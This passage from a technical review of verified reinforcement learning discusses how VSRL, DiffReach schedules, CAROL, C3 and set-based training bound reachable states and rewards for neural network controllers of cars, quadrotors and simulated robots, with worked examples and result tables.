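VSRL requires a known, deterministic model of the dynamics in the form of a ReLU network. In the experiments these networks were small, with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons. Wu and colleagues tested the method on keeping a car in its lane, driving past five moving obstacles, flying a two-dimensional quadrotor past five fixed or five moving obstacles, and flying a three-dimensional quadrotor past five fixed ones. The designer chooses a box of initial states, $X_0$, and a target horizon, $K$. Training then proceeds as follows:

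1. Train a controller with an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm, using only sampled trajectories.
2. Divide $X_0$ into a grid of cells.
3. For each $k$ from 1 to $K$, bound the state at step $k$ from every cell. Train on the cells whose bounds touch the unsafe set, until none do or the program reaches a limit on attempts.
4. At the end of each phase, put the cells whose bounds came close to the unsafe set into a buffer, together with the step number, and keep training on them in later phases.

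A curriculum is a training schedule that goes from easy tasks to hard ones. Here the short horizons come first because their bounds are tight enough to give a useful gradient. By the time training reaches step 30, it has already adjusted the controller so that the bounds on the first 29 steps are fairly tight. Pretraining helps in the same way, since the first phase starts with a controller that can already drive or fly.

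Splitting every dimension of the 12-dimensional quadrotor state in half would give 4,096 grid cells, and most of those splits would do little to tighten the bounds near an obstacle. VSRL instead differentiates the safety penalty with respect to the cell's radius in each dimension, and splits the dimensions with the largest derivatives until it reaches a fixed number of cells. For obstacle avoidance, Wu and colleagues prioritize location and angle. The verifier can also split cells further as needed, to a minimum size of 0.025 in the driving tasks and 0.00625 for the three-dimensional quadrotor.

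The loss in phase $k$ is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathcal L_{\text{bound}}, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{bound}} = \sum_{S \text{ failed}} C\big(\hat R_k(S)\big) + \sum_{(S, i) \in B} C\big(\hat R_i(S)\big),$$

where $\hat R_k(S)$ is the box for step $k$ starting from cell $S$, $B$ is the buffer, and $C$ is the product penalty, which is zero if the box avoids the unsafe set. Cells that pass comfortably do not appear in the bound term, so the program spends its time on the difficult ones.

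The buffer is needed because a safety proof must cover every step, while phase $k$ checks only step $k$. Suppose that in phase 20 the controller learns to avoid an obstacle by turning left earlier, and the new path passes too close to a different obstacle at step 12. If the affected cells were already close to that obstacle in phase 12, they are in the buffer, and the loss increases. The buffer can miss cells that were far from danger in phase 12, so VSRL still verifies all $K$ steps at the end. The program groups neighboring steps and handles each group with one graph to avoid building a separate graph for every stored step.

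VSRL recalculates the weight $\lambda$ as training proceeds:

$$\lambda = \min\!\left(\lambda_{\max},\; a\, \frac{\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}}{\mathcal L_{\text{bound}}}\right).$$

Below the cap, the bound term always equals $a$ times the reinforcement learning loss, whether the raw penalty is a million or a thousandth. For this to work, the program must treat $\lambda$ as a constant when it differentiates. Otherwise the ratio would cancel and the bound would have no effect on the weights. With $\lambda$ held constant,

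$$\lambda\, \nabla \mathcal L_{\text{bound}} = a\, \mathcal L_{\text{RL}}\, \frac{\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{bound}}}{\mathcal L_{\text{bound}}} = a\, \mathcal L_{\text{RL}}\, \nabla \log \mathcal L_{\text{bound}},$$

so the rule has the same effect as minimizing the logarithm of the penalty. A huge early penalty can't drown out the reward, and a tiny late one still matters until $\lambda$ reaches its cap. Wu and colleagues also clip the bound loss to keep training stable.

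If a phase runs out of attempts without succeeding, the program moves on to the next step anyway, and the published code adds "not verified" to the name of the saved controller. In their instructions for the code, Wu and colleagues tell the user to stop training when it reaches the target horizon or when the reward drops significantly. The horizon that the curriculum reaches therefore depends partly on how much reward the user is willing to give up.

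### Restarting from an intermediate box

A curriculum does not shrink the graph for a late step, so VSRL uses incremental verification to shorten it. VSRL picks intermediate steps $0 < k_1 < k_2 < \dots < k_n = k$, bounds the state at $k_1$, and uses the resulting box as a new input for the segment from $k_1$ to $k_2$, repeating this until it reaches $k$. Only the last segment, from $k_{n-1}$ to $k_n$, goes into the graph for backpropagation, so memory use depends on the length of that segment rather than on $k$.

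Wu and colleagues timed 20 training epochs on a single grid cell, with and without incremental verification:

| Task | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following, incremental | 9.4 s | 9.4 s | 17.4 s | 24.8 s |
| Lane following, full graph | 9.6 s | 38.1 s | 105.9 s | 185.5 s |
| Vehicle avoidance, incremental | 14.0 s | 16.1 s | 19.8 s | 25.5 s |
| Vehicle avoidance, full graph | 14.1 s | 47.6 s | 110.5 s | 187.1 s |
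| 2D quadrotor, incremental | 8.4 s | 13.7 s | 15.9 s | 19.6 s |
| 2D quadrotor, full graph | 8.8 s | 35.8 s | 86.8 s | 152.1 s |

With the full graph, going from 5 to 20 steps multiplied the time by 13 to 19, roughly the square of the increase in steps. With incremental verification, the time only about doubled. The full graph slowed down much sooner for the three-dimensional quadrotor, from 31 seconds at 5 steps to 404 seconds at 8, while the incremental version took 50 seconds at 8 steps. Wu and colleagues do not compare the controllers that the two versions produce, so the table doesn't show whether incremental verification makes training less effective.

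Each intermediate box brings back the wrapping effect, although drawing a box every several steps instead of every step limits it. Rober and How tried different maximum segment lengths when verifying finished controllers. Once the maximum was long enough for the proof to succeed, every longer maximum they tried also worked.

The second is that the gradient ignores everything before the last segment. Drawing boxes does not require this. Chaudhury and colleagues draw a box at every step, but they compute the loss over all the boxes and differentiate it through the whole sequence.

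Cutting the gradient does no harm in the simplest case, where the controller multiplies the width by $q$ at every step. The width after $T$ steps is then $q^T w_0$, and its derivative with respect to $q$ is $T q^{T-1} w_0$. Differentiating only the last $m$ steps gives $m q^{T-1} w_0$, which has the correct sign and is $m/T$ times the full derivative. Wu and colleagues argue similarly that tightening the last segment tends to tighten the whole sequence, because the same controller acts at every step.

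The argument is weaker when the right action depends on where the system is. Consider a vehicle that moves 1 unit per step and can slow down by at most 0.1 per step. If the last segment has 5 steps and begins 3 units from a wall, the vehicle still travels $1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 4$ units under full braking and hits the wall. It should have braked earlier, but the gradient does not reach the earlier commands. Training on this segment can change them only by accident, through weights they share with later commands. A 10-step segment would begin 8 units from the wall, which leaves enough room to stop, since a full stop takes 5.5 units. Wu and colleagues advance several steps at a time for a similar reason, which is that a controller that keeps the system safe at step $k$ may leave it moving toward the unsafe set too fast to be safe at step $k+1$.

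Training recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time using the same weights, involves the same trade-off. Engineers often send the gradient back only a fixed number of steps, a method called truncated backpropagation through time. Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, explain that this biases the gradient toward short-term dependencies. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) states that with a fixed truncation length, there is generally no guarantee on the size of the bias or on convergence. To correct the bias, Tallec and Ollivier occasionally look further back and reweight the gradient so that it is correct on average. Something similar might work for reachable sets, but the occasional long pass would still have to fit in memory.

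VSRL partly makes up for the missing gradient with its reinforcement learning loss, which depends on rewards and violations over sampled episodes. This loss can therefore train the controller to brake early if a sampled vehicle hits the wall, but not if a collision appears only in the bounds or the samples miss it.

For the final check, the verifier that Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026 keeps the entire loop in one graph. When the bound is too loose, the verifier can split the range of a state at an intermediate step, which tightens the bounds on every part of the dynamics that uses that state.

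### Separate controllers for different starts

The curriculum may end with some cells still unproved. Wu and colleagues handle these by adding controllers. The program verifies the trained controller over all $K$ steps from every cell, records the cells that pass, and groups the rest by the kind of violation. With two obstacles, for example, one group might hit the first obstacle, another the second, and a third either one. For each group, the program fine-tunes a copy of the controller using the same curriculum, verifies the copy, and repeats the process with any cells that still fail. The resulting lookup table stores a controller for each verified cell. At the start of a run, the system finds the cell that contains its state and uses that cell's controller for the whole run.

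One network may not be enough because a ReLU network is a continuous function, so nearby states get similar commands. Suppose the vehicle should pass an obstacle on the left when it starts on the left, and on the right when it starts on the right. With a single network, there must be some start in between from which the vehicle hits the obstacle or stops short of it. Switching between two networks at a cell boundary removes this constraint.

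| Task | Verified horizon | Controllers used | Cells proved with one controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 steps | 1 | 100% |
| Vehicle avoidance | 50 steps | 2 | 99.0% |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 steps | 4 | 97.6% |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 steps | 2 | 96.9% |
| 3D quadrotor | 15 steps | not stated | 74.7% |

With the extra controllers, every task reached 100% of cells, while controllers from existing safe reinforcement learning methods were verified for at most 14 steps. One quadrotor step is 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps cover one second of a ten-second episode and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds.

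The last column comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The result strongly supports using separate controllers on the three-dimensional quadrotor, where a single controller left a quarter of the cells unproved. However, the additional controllers also received additional training, so a fairer comparison would have given the single controller the same amount of extra training. The curriculum and the buffer were not ablated, so it's unclear how much of the improvement in the verified horizon comes from them and how much from pretraining and the grid.

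The procedure is not guaranteed to finish, because it stops only when every cell has a verified controller. This never happens if some starting state in $X_0$ is unsafe under every controller, or if the bounds for some cell stay too loose. The number of groups can also grow exponentially with the number of constraints. For example, five obstacles allow up to 31 combinations. Wu and colleagues expect far fewer in practice, because a pretrained controller rarely violates many constraints at once.

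### DiffReach's training schedules

Shen and Chou's 2026 method for training with the DiffReach engine also lengthens the horizon gradually, but it has a different aim. VSRL penalizes a box only if it touches the unsafe set, so a wide box in open space costs nothing. Shen and Chou penalize width everywhere and leave obstacles to a planner that runs later. For each training episode they add up the widths of the reachable sets over all steps $t$ and state variables $j$, and put the logarithm of the total into the loss:

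$$V = \sum_{t} \sum_{j} \operatorname{width}(\hat R_{t,j}), \qquad \mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \operatorname{mean}\big(\log(1 + V)\big).$$

The mean is over episodes, and the logarithm keeps one bad episode from dominating it. If two episodes have totals of 10 and 1,000,000, they contribute 2.4 and 13.8 to the sum. Without the logarithm, the second would contribute 100,000 times as much as the first. VSRL's adaptive weight has much the same effect. Neither helps once a bound has become infinite, so the early sets have to be small enough to keep the bounds finite.

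When the network is a controller, the task loss measures how well it imitates an existing controller. Shen and Chou run a standard controller on random reference signals and record its commands and the resulting states. The task loss combines the squared error in the network's commands with the squared error in the states they lead to.

Shen and Chou found that training could become unstable when the horizon and the perturbation radius were both large. They therefore start with a one-step horizon and a large radius, then raise the horizon on a logarithmic schedule while lowering the radius to its target. Image classifiers are usually trained the opposite way, with a radius that starts at zero and rises. The schedule probably works because the growing horizon and shrinking radius offset each other, since one step from a large box and many steps from a small box can produce sets of similar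 size. The schedule depends only on the number of training iterations, whereas VSRL moves to the next phase only after a successful proof or a fixed number of attempts. Shen and Chou do not report a run without the schedule, so its contribution is as uncertain as that of VSRL's curriculum.

The experiments used a quadrotor and a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, with 1,000 random initial sets. Compared with ordinary training, certified training gave slightly worse prediction or tracking but much tighter reachable sets. The baseline for tightness was a box drawn around the states reached by running 64 samples from each initial set through the true dynamics. The certified sets were much closer in volume to these boxes than the sets from ordinary training were. This comparison makes the certified sets look somewhat looser than they are, because a 12-dimensional box has 4,096 corners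 and 64 samples will usually miss the extremes.

Shen and Chou also examined how the quadrotor bounds hold up over horizons as much as five times as long. The table gives the median ratio between the certified volume and the volume found by dense sampling, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the bound adds nothing to what the samples covered:

| | Base horizon | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
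| Learned dynamics model | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Controller | 1.86 | 2.16 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 18.62 |
| Controller, initial set split into 8 | 1.92 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.04 | 6.24 |

For the controller, the volume ratio rises from 1.86 at the base horizon to 18.6 at five times that length. Splitting the initial set along the quadrotor's three orientation angles (roll, pitch and yaw) reduces the 18.6 to 6.2. A volume ratio can make the bounds look looser than they are in any one direction. If the volume covers all 12 state variables, sides that are 28% too long give a ratio of about 19.

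But the table leaves out every trajectory whose reachable set became infinite. These unstable cases made up 42% of the controller's trajectories without splitting and 24% with it. If the 42% applies to the longest horizon, the median over all trajectories would fall at about the 86th percentile of the finite ones, so the typical result is worse than 18.6. The exclusion also helps explain why splitting appears to loosen the bounds at twice the base horizon, where the ratio rises from 2.16 to 2.98. Splitting makes some infinite sets finite but very large, and these then count toward the median.

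The bounds for the dynamics model stay much tighter over long horizons than those for the controller, but the dynamics model is also easier to bound. It tracks only the quadrotor's three position coordinates, and each step requires one pass through a small network. The controller runs in a loop with all 12 state variables, and the engine has to bound the vehicle's continuous rotation between commands.

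## How are bounds combined with a reward?

VSRL and the DiffReach training schedule bound the states a system can reach and compute the reward or imitation error separately from sampled runs. A verifier can bound the reward too, because it is a function of states and commands. CAROL, which Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri introduced in 2023, trains on a lower bound on the reward. Set-based reinforcement learning instead penalizes the size of the output sets of two networks, the controller and a second network that estimates future reward. Like SA-PPO and RADIAL, CAROL and set-based reinforcement learning deal with sensor errors of up to $\epsilon$ per coordinate.

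### CAROL's bound on a rollout

Yang and colleagues built CAROL on model-based policy optimization (MBPO), an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains the controller on runs simulated in that model. The model is a neural network, so a verifier can pass a box through it. To bound the reward over $T$ steps, the program starts from one sampled state and repeats the following:

1. Widen the state box by $\epsilon$ to cover every possible sensor reading.
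2. Pass the readings through the controller to get a box of commands.
3. Pass the original state box and the commands through the model to get boxes for the next state and the reward.
4. Widen both by the measured model error, and add the reward interval to the running total.

Step 3 uses the original state box because a sensor error changes the controller's input but not the system's actual state. CAROL also assumes that random noise does not depend on the state, so each random draw shifts a box without widening it. The program averages the lower bounds from many draws.

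The two-step example from the comparison with classifiers shows the calculation. The state starts at 1, the sensor can be off by 0.5, and the controller outputs the reading. Let the reward at each step be the state plus the command, and leave out the noise, which averages to zero:

| Step | State | Command | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $[0.5, 1.5]$ | $[1.5, 2.5]$ |
| 2 | $[1.5, 2.5]$ | $[1, 3]$ | $[2.5, 5.5]$ |
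| Total | | | $[4, 8]$ |

With accurate readings the total is 6, so sensor errors can lower it by at most 2. If the two errors are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the total is $6 + 3e_1 + e_2$, which has a minimum of 4, so the interval is exact. The dependency problem does not loosen the interval here because the command never counteracts the state.

### The loss and its multiplier

CAROL's robustness loss is the nominal reward minus the certified lower bound:

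$$\mathcal L_{\text{bound}} = R_{\text{nominal}} - R_{\min}.$$

In the example this is $6 - 4 = 2$. A controller that earns almost nothing, with or without errors, would score close to zero, so the ordinary reinforcement learning loss has to keep the reward high. The designer chooses a tolerated loss $\Delta$, and training looks for

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(\mathcal L_{\text{bound}}(\theta) - \Delta\big).$$

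Here $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts to enforce a constraint. After each update of the controller, the program sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha'(\mathcal L_{\text{bound}} - \Delta)\big).$$

With $\Delta = 1$ and a step size $\alpha'$ of 0.1, a robustness loss of 2 raises $\lambda$ by 0.1 per update, and a loss of 0.4 lowers it by 0.06. VSRL sets its weight from the current ratio of two losses, while CAROL's weight accumulates past violations. Constrained reinforcement learning also uses an accumulating weight, but with sampled violations.

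The design allows a rollout of any length, but Yang and colleagues trained on single-step rollouts in all their experiments. In the example, a one-step loss would be 0.5 instead of 2. The first sensor error adds 0.5 to the loss immediately and another 1 through the next state, and a one-step loss misses the later part. One advantage of short rollouts is that they start from a single state, so there is no state uncertainty for the command to cancel. Another is that each training step takes only about twice as long as in MBPO. But with single-step rollouts, CAROL was trained on one decision at a time, like SA-PPO and RADIAL, and the bounds over longer runs come from the evaluation.

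### CAROL on simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained with intervals and gradually raised the radius to 0.075 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.05 for Ant and Walker2d. The table shows the average reward over 100 episodes, first without an attack and then under an attack that searches within the training radius for the reading that changes the command most.

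| Robot | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 → 2,874 | 3,424 → 3,214 | 3,547 → 3,100 | 3,290 → 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 → 406 | 5,369 → 5,327 | 4,694 → 4,479 | 5,697 → 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 → 2,315 | 3,194 → 3,232 | 3,686 → 3,410 | 5,822 → 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 → 3,617 | 4,272 → 4,444 | 2,935 → 3,023 | 3,784 → 3,774 |

CAROL had the highest reward under attack on Ant and HalfCheetah, but its lead over SA-PPO on Ant was only 35 points, well within the spread between episodes. SA-PPO and RADIAL build on PPO rather than MBPO, so comparing CAROL with MBPO is more informative. On Ant, the attack cut MBPO's reward by 90% and CAROL's by 6%. On HalfCheetah, CAROL's reward was 24% lower than MBPO's without an attack, and it fell by 32% under attack.

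The certified results are much more limited. Yang and colleagues used CROWN for the final check, with a radius of 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller than the training radii. They chose this radius because bounds loosen over many steps. Even at this radius, CAROL no longer had a good certified reward on Ant at 10 steps or on HalfCheetah at 20, while a full episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

CAROL still had consistently better certified rewards than SA-PPO and RADIAL. To make the comparison fair, Yang and colleagues checked all the controllers on five separately trained environment models. When they assumed the model was perfect, certified rewards rose and the bounds on Walker2d stayed reasonable over longer horizons, so part of the limitation comes from the allowance for model error.

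### What CAROL's theorems guarantee

Let $\hat R$ be the average of $N$ certified lower bounds, $s$ their standard deviation, and $R$ the true expected reward under the worst sensor errors. Yang and colleagues' first theorem gives a lower limit on $R$ that fails with a chance of at most $\delta$:

$$R \;\ge\; \hat R \;-\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{\delta N}} \;-\; \big(1 - (1-\delta_E)^T\big)\, C.$$

The middle term covers sampling error. At 95% confidence, with the 25 starting states used in the experiments, it is 0.89 times the standard deviation of the individual bounds. The last term covers the chance $\delta_E$ that the model's error at a given step exceeds the allowance. The experiments used $\delta_E = 0.1$, so the factor multiplying $C$ is 0.65 at ten steps and 0.88 at twenty. $C$ can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the controller and model together amplify an error by 50%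 per step, $C$ is 64 times as large at twenty steps as at ten. Yang and colleagues plot $\hat R$ as the certified reward, without subtracting either term.

The theorem also assumes that the model error is within the allowance with probability $1-\delta_E$ at every state and command. Yang and colleagues measured the error on held-out data, which gives little evidence about rarely visited states that an attack might reach. The constant $C$ also seems too small. The proof takes the growth of an error per step to be the model's sensitivity times the controller's, which leaves out the direct effect of the current state on the next. For a controller that always outputs the same command, this product is zero, even if the dynamics double every error.

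According to the second theorem, training converges to a robust policy that the verifier can certify. The only proof given is that the algorithm is a standard primal-dual method, which alternates between improving the weights and adjusting the multiplier. The usual convergence guarantees for these methods require a convex problem and at least one solution that satisfies the constraint. A neural network's loss is not convex, and $\Delta$ may be too small for any controller to achieve. Suppose the weights reach a local minimum where the robustness loss is 2 and $\Delta$ is 1. The multiplier then grows forever, which only makes it harder for the weights to leave that minimum. The proof therefore does not establish convergence for the networks used in the experiments.

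### A verifier's score as part of the reward

Two of CAROL's developers were more cautious in a later project on internet traffic. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, trained a network that adjusts how much data a sender may have in transit. They write that the method "will not necessarily arrive at a controller that provably satisfies a property". In theory, one can make the constrained problem convex by choosing randomly among several controllers, because expected rewards are then linear in the probabilities. They left this step out and fixed $\lambda$ in advance:

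$$R_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda) R + \lambda R_{\text{verifier}}.$$

The verifier's reward is the fraction of the bounded output that lies in the required range. If the controller must not increase the amount of data and the bound on the change is $[-1, 3]$, the reward is 0.25. The reinforcement learning algorithm treats this like any other reward, so it doesn't need to differentiate the verifier. However, $[1, 3]$ and $[100, 300]$ both earn zero, so moving closer to the required range doesn't increase the reward until the bound overlaps that range.

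The verifier proved that C3 responds correctly to long delays at 50% to 66% of time steps, which is 2.2 to 3.6 times the share for Orca, the controller C3 is based on. During ordinary training, Orca's reward rose while its verifier score fell, so improving the average did not improve the worst case. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 0.75 cut C3's delays by another 42% but lowered its use of the available bandwidth by 10.1%. C3 trained at 6.2 epochs per second with the input range split into five pieces, compared with 29.6 for Orca. C3 checks properties of single decisions only, so it does not address the long-horizon problem.

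### Bounding returns by sampling

Work from 2025 also bounds total reward without passing boxes through a model. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains controllers to tolerate larger perturbations while keeping their expected reward above a target $\xi$. It applies to a randomized controller, whose readings include normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that, with this noise, the total reward is at least $r$ with probability at least $p$. If rewards are never negative, the expected reward then stays above $\xi$ for any perturbation of size up to

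$$\sigma\,\big[\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\xi / r)\big],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $r = 100$, $p = 0.99$ and $\xi = 50$, this is 0.23. The bound doesn't loosen from step to step as a box does, but the limit applies to the whole trajectory. If an attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over 100 steps, each step gets only 0.023.

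Average reward can hide rare disasters, so *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds exponential utility instead:

$$U = -\tfrac{1}{b}\ln \mathbb E\big[e^{-bR}\big].$$

A larger $b$ gives bad outcomes more weight. If a run earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, the mean is 5, but the utility is 3.8 for $b = 0.1$ and 0.7 for $b = 1$. Training with some risk aversion generally improved the certified bounds, especially under strong perturbations, but too much made them worse.

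*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* combines set-based training with sampling. After training, it measures how far commands deviate in trial runs from different camera positions and uses a high quantile of these deviations as a radius. With 99 trial runs and a 90% target, for example, the radius would be the 90th smallest deviation. The resulting guarantee holds on average over camera positions drawn from the same distribution, and it covers commands rather than reward.

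### Gradient sets

Set-based training began with classifiers. Koller and colleagues pass a zonotope of possible inputs through the network and compute a loss from the center $c$ and generators $G$ of the output:

$$\mathcal L = (1-\tau)\,\ell(c) + \frac{\tau}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{ij} G_{ij}^2},$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $n$ is the number of outputs and $\tau$ sets the weight of the size penalty. Differentiating this loss gives one vector $c'$ for the center and a matrix $G'$ for the generators. Together these form another zonotope, so each output $c + G\beta$ has its own gradient, $c' + G'\beta$. The size penalty pulls every point toward the center.

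The weights still receive a single gradient. For a layer whose input set has center $c_{\text{in}}$ and generators $G_{\text{in}}$, the derivative with respect to the weights is $c'c_{\text{in}}^\top + G'G_{\text{in}}^\top$, which follows from the chain rule for any loss on $c$ and $G$. Set-based training differs from IBP in its loss, which penalizes the size of the set in every direction, whereas IBP trains on one worst-case output.

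Koller and colleagues compared their method with IBP, with SABR (certified training on smaller boxes) and with TRADES, which trains on attacks. The table gives ordinary accuracy, followed by the share of test images that a single zonotope pass could verify:

| Dataset | TRADES | IBP | SABR | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% / 0% | 97.8% / 95.6% | 97.9% / 92.8% | 98.8% / 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0% / 0% | 46.5% / 36.8% | 54.2% / 40.0% | 63.9% / 37.8% |
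| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.3% / 0% | 72.3% / 46.9% | 81.8% / 12.6% | 82.7% / 39.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28.1% / 0% | 9.6% / 2.9% | 13.7% / 3.7% | 16.7% / 0.02% |

Set-based training had higher standard accuracy than IBP and SABR on every dataset, but it had the highest verified accuracy only on MNIST. On Tiny ImageNet, its verified accuracy was almost zero. A slower, more precise verifier would probably raise some of the verified accuracies, especially for SABR, which was originally evaluated with one.

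The size penalty also seems to explain only part of the result. In a separate MNIST test, the network reached 89.4% verified accuracy with $\tau = 0$, which removes the penalty, and 94.0% with $\tau = 0.1$. Training probably works without the penalty because the center already depends on the size of the set. In the earlier ReLU example, the input range $[-1, 2]$ is centered at 0.5, but the output zonotope is centered at 0.67. A loss on the center alone therefore still gives a gradient that reflects the set's width.

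*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* uses the same kind of computation to simultaneously train and verify a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

### Sets for the actor and the critic

Wendl, Koller and colleagues used gradient sets to train controllers in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (revised 2026). They start from an algorithm with two networks. The actor is the controller, and the critic estimates the total future reward of a command in a given state. Normally the actor learns by shifting its command in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

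In the set-based version, the program places a zonotope of radius $\epsilon$ around the current state and passes it through the actor to get a set of commands. The environment then executes the center of this set, plus some exploration noise. Two variants differ in where they measure size:

- **SA-PC** (set-based actor, point-based critic) penalizes the set of commands. The critic trains in the ordinary way.
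- **SA-SC** (set-based actor, set-based critic) also passes the states and commands through the critic, and penalizes the resulting set of values when it trains either network.

A weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two penalties on the actor:

$$\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\Big[\omega \sum_j \ln w_j + (1-\omega)\ln w_Q\Big],$$

where $w_j$ is the width of the command set in coordinate $j$, $w_Q$ is the width of the value set and $\eta$ is the overall weight. SA-PC corresponds to $\omega = 1$.

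For example, suppose the commands range over $[1.5, 2.5]$, with center 2 and one generator of 0.5, and the critic gives higher commands higher values, with a slope of 1. With $\eta = \epsilon = 0.1$, the values Wendl and colleagues used, the derivative of the log-width penalty with respect to the generator is $1/0.5 = 2$. If a step of size 0.1 acted directly on the set, the center would move up to 2.1 and the generator would shrink to 0.3, narrowing the range to $[1.8, 2.4]$.

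Because the penalty is logarithmic, halving a wide set lowers it as much as halving a narrow one. With several commands, the logarithms sum to the logarithm of the bounding box's volume, so the penalty, like a volume penalty, mostly thins sides that are already thin. It falls toward minus infinity as the set shrinks to a point, whereas Shen and Chou's $\log(1+V)$ falls only to zero. Only the reward prevents the actor from ignoring its sensors. In tests on a quadrotor that moves only up and down, very large values of $\eta$ slowed or prevented convergence.

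### Verification results

Wendl and colleagues tested four systems with two to six state variables: the one-dimensional quadrotor, a two-dimensional quadrotor, an inverted pendulum and a vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle. After training, they used the reachability tool CORA to bound the closed loop's states under the true equations of motion. From these bounds they computed a lower bound on total reward, which they call verified performance.

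The printed formula for this lower bound can be too optimistic. It measures the width of a weighted sum of coordinates, in which movements in opposite directions cancel. If the goal is the origin and the state can be $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, the sum is 0 at both points, although the formula should give a distance of 2. This matters little for the pendulum and the one-dimensional quadrotor, where one coordinate has only 1% of the other's weight, but it could affect the other two systems. The proofs of obstacle avoidance do not rely on this formula.

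The set-based controllers could be verified at sensor errors up to nine times as large as the other methods allowed. They were also faster to verify. The vehicle task shows this across four tools:

| Verifier | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423.5 s | 2.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130.1 s | 20.7 s |
| JuliaReach | could not verify | 4.5 s |
| NNV | could not verify | 1,903.2 s |

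CORA ran 213 times faster and CROWN-Reach about six times faster. Training used CORA's zonotope calculations, so some of the gain is probably specific to that tool. But all four tools ran faster, which shows that training also made the controller easier to verify in general.

On the one-dimensional quadrotor, the SA-PC controller was the most robust at large sensor errors, but it flew at lower vertical speeds and reached the goal later. At small errors, its verified performance was worse than that of other controllers. Controllers trained with intermediate values of $\omega$ recovered much of this loss and were still more robust than those trained the standard way.

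SA-PC took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as the standard algorithm on three of the small systems, and SA-SC took 4.2 to 5.3 times as long. On the MuJoCo robot Hopper, SA-PC took 7.7 times as long (344 seconds instead of 45 for ten episodes), which Wendl and colleagues call a moderate increase.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Wendl and colleagues also trained controllers on individual bad sensor readings, using three attack methods: Naive, Grad and MAD. Controllers trained on Naive or Grad attacks beat standard training when they faced the same kind of attack. But none of the three methods improved verified performance on any system. Wendl and colleagues conclude that adversarial training only helps against the attack used in training.

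A poor lower bound can mean that a controller is fragile or that the bound is loose. TRADES illustrates the second possibility. Its MNIST network classified 98.4% of images correctly under attack, but a single zonotope pass verified none of them. Adversarially trained controllers may likewise be more robust than these tools can prove.

No available tool can compute reachable sets for Hopper, so Wendl and colleagues could only test the controllers with attacks and random noise. SA-PC did better than the alternatives, but they consider the same kind of evidence insufficient for adversarial training. CAROL does produce bounds for Hopper, though only for a learned model and over short horizons.

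Attacks can also search for states that violate the condition the verifier will later check. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) does this while training a controller together with a storage function, an energy-like function that limits the effect of disturbances. It keeps the worst states in a buffer and trains on them. The training objective therefore matches the proof, but it is still evaluated at individual points.

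### What each penalty favors

The unstable system from the discussion of SA-PPO shows how much the choice of penalty matters. The next state is $2x + u$, the command is $-k$ times the reading, and the state starts at zero. With a gain of $k = 0.5$, errors grow by 50% per step, while with $k = 1.5$ they halve. Let the reward be minus the distance of the next state from zero. Lower numbers are better in every row:

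| Quantity penalized | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1.5$ | Favored gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the command set | $1\epsilon$ | $3\epsilon$ | 0.5 |
| Width of the value set, with an exact ten-step critic | $170\epsilon$ | $1\epsilon$ | 1.5 |
| Lost reward over one step | $0.5\epsilon$ | $1.5\epsilon$ | 0.5 |
| Lost reward over ten steps, exact | $160\epsilon$ | $27\epsilon$ | 1.5 |
| Lost reward over ten steps, bounded with intervals | $5{,}294\epsilon$ | $231{,}711\epsilon$ | 0.5 |

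SA-PC's penalty on commands favors the weaker controller, for the same reason as SA-PPO's. This is consistent with the quadrotor's slow flight, although the reward was evidently strong enough to keep it stable. A bound on lost reward accounts for the dynamics, but in this example it favors the better gain only if the rollout has at least five steps and the bound tracks how the command depends on the state. CAROL's training used one-step rollouts and interval bounds, which don't track that dependence.

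The value set does well here without any bounds on the dynamics, because the critic has already learned the long-term effect of each command. But the value set depends on an accurate critic, and SA-SC also penalizes the critic for producing a wide value set. The critic can reduce that penalty by assigning similar values to all states, which makes it less useful to the actor. Wendl and colleagues saw signs of this when they increased the critic's penalty weight from 0.01 to 1. The critic's estimates became much flatter, training had trouble converging, and verified performance at small sensor errors fell.

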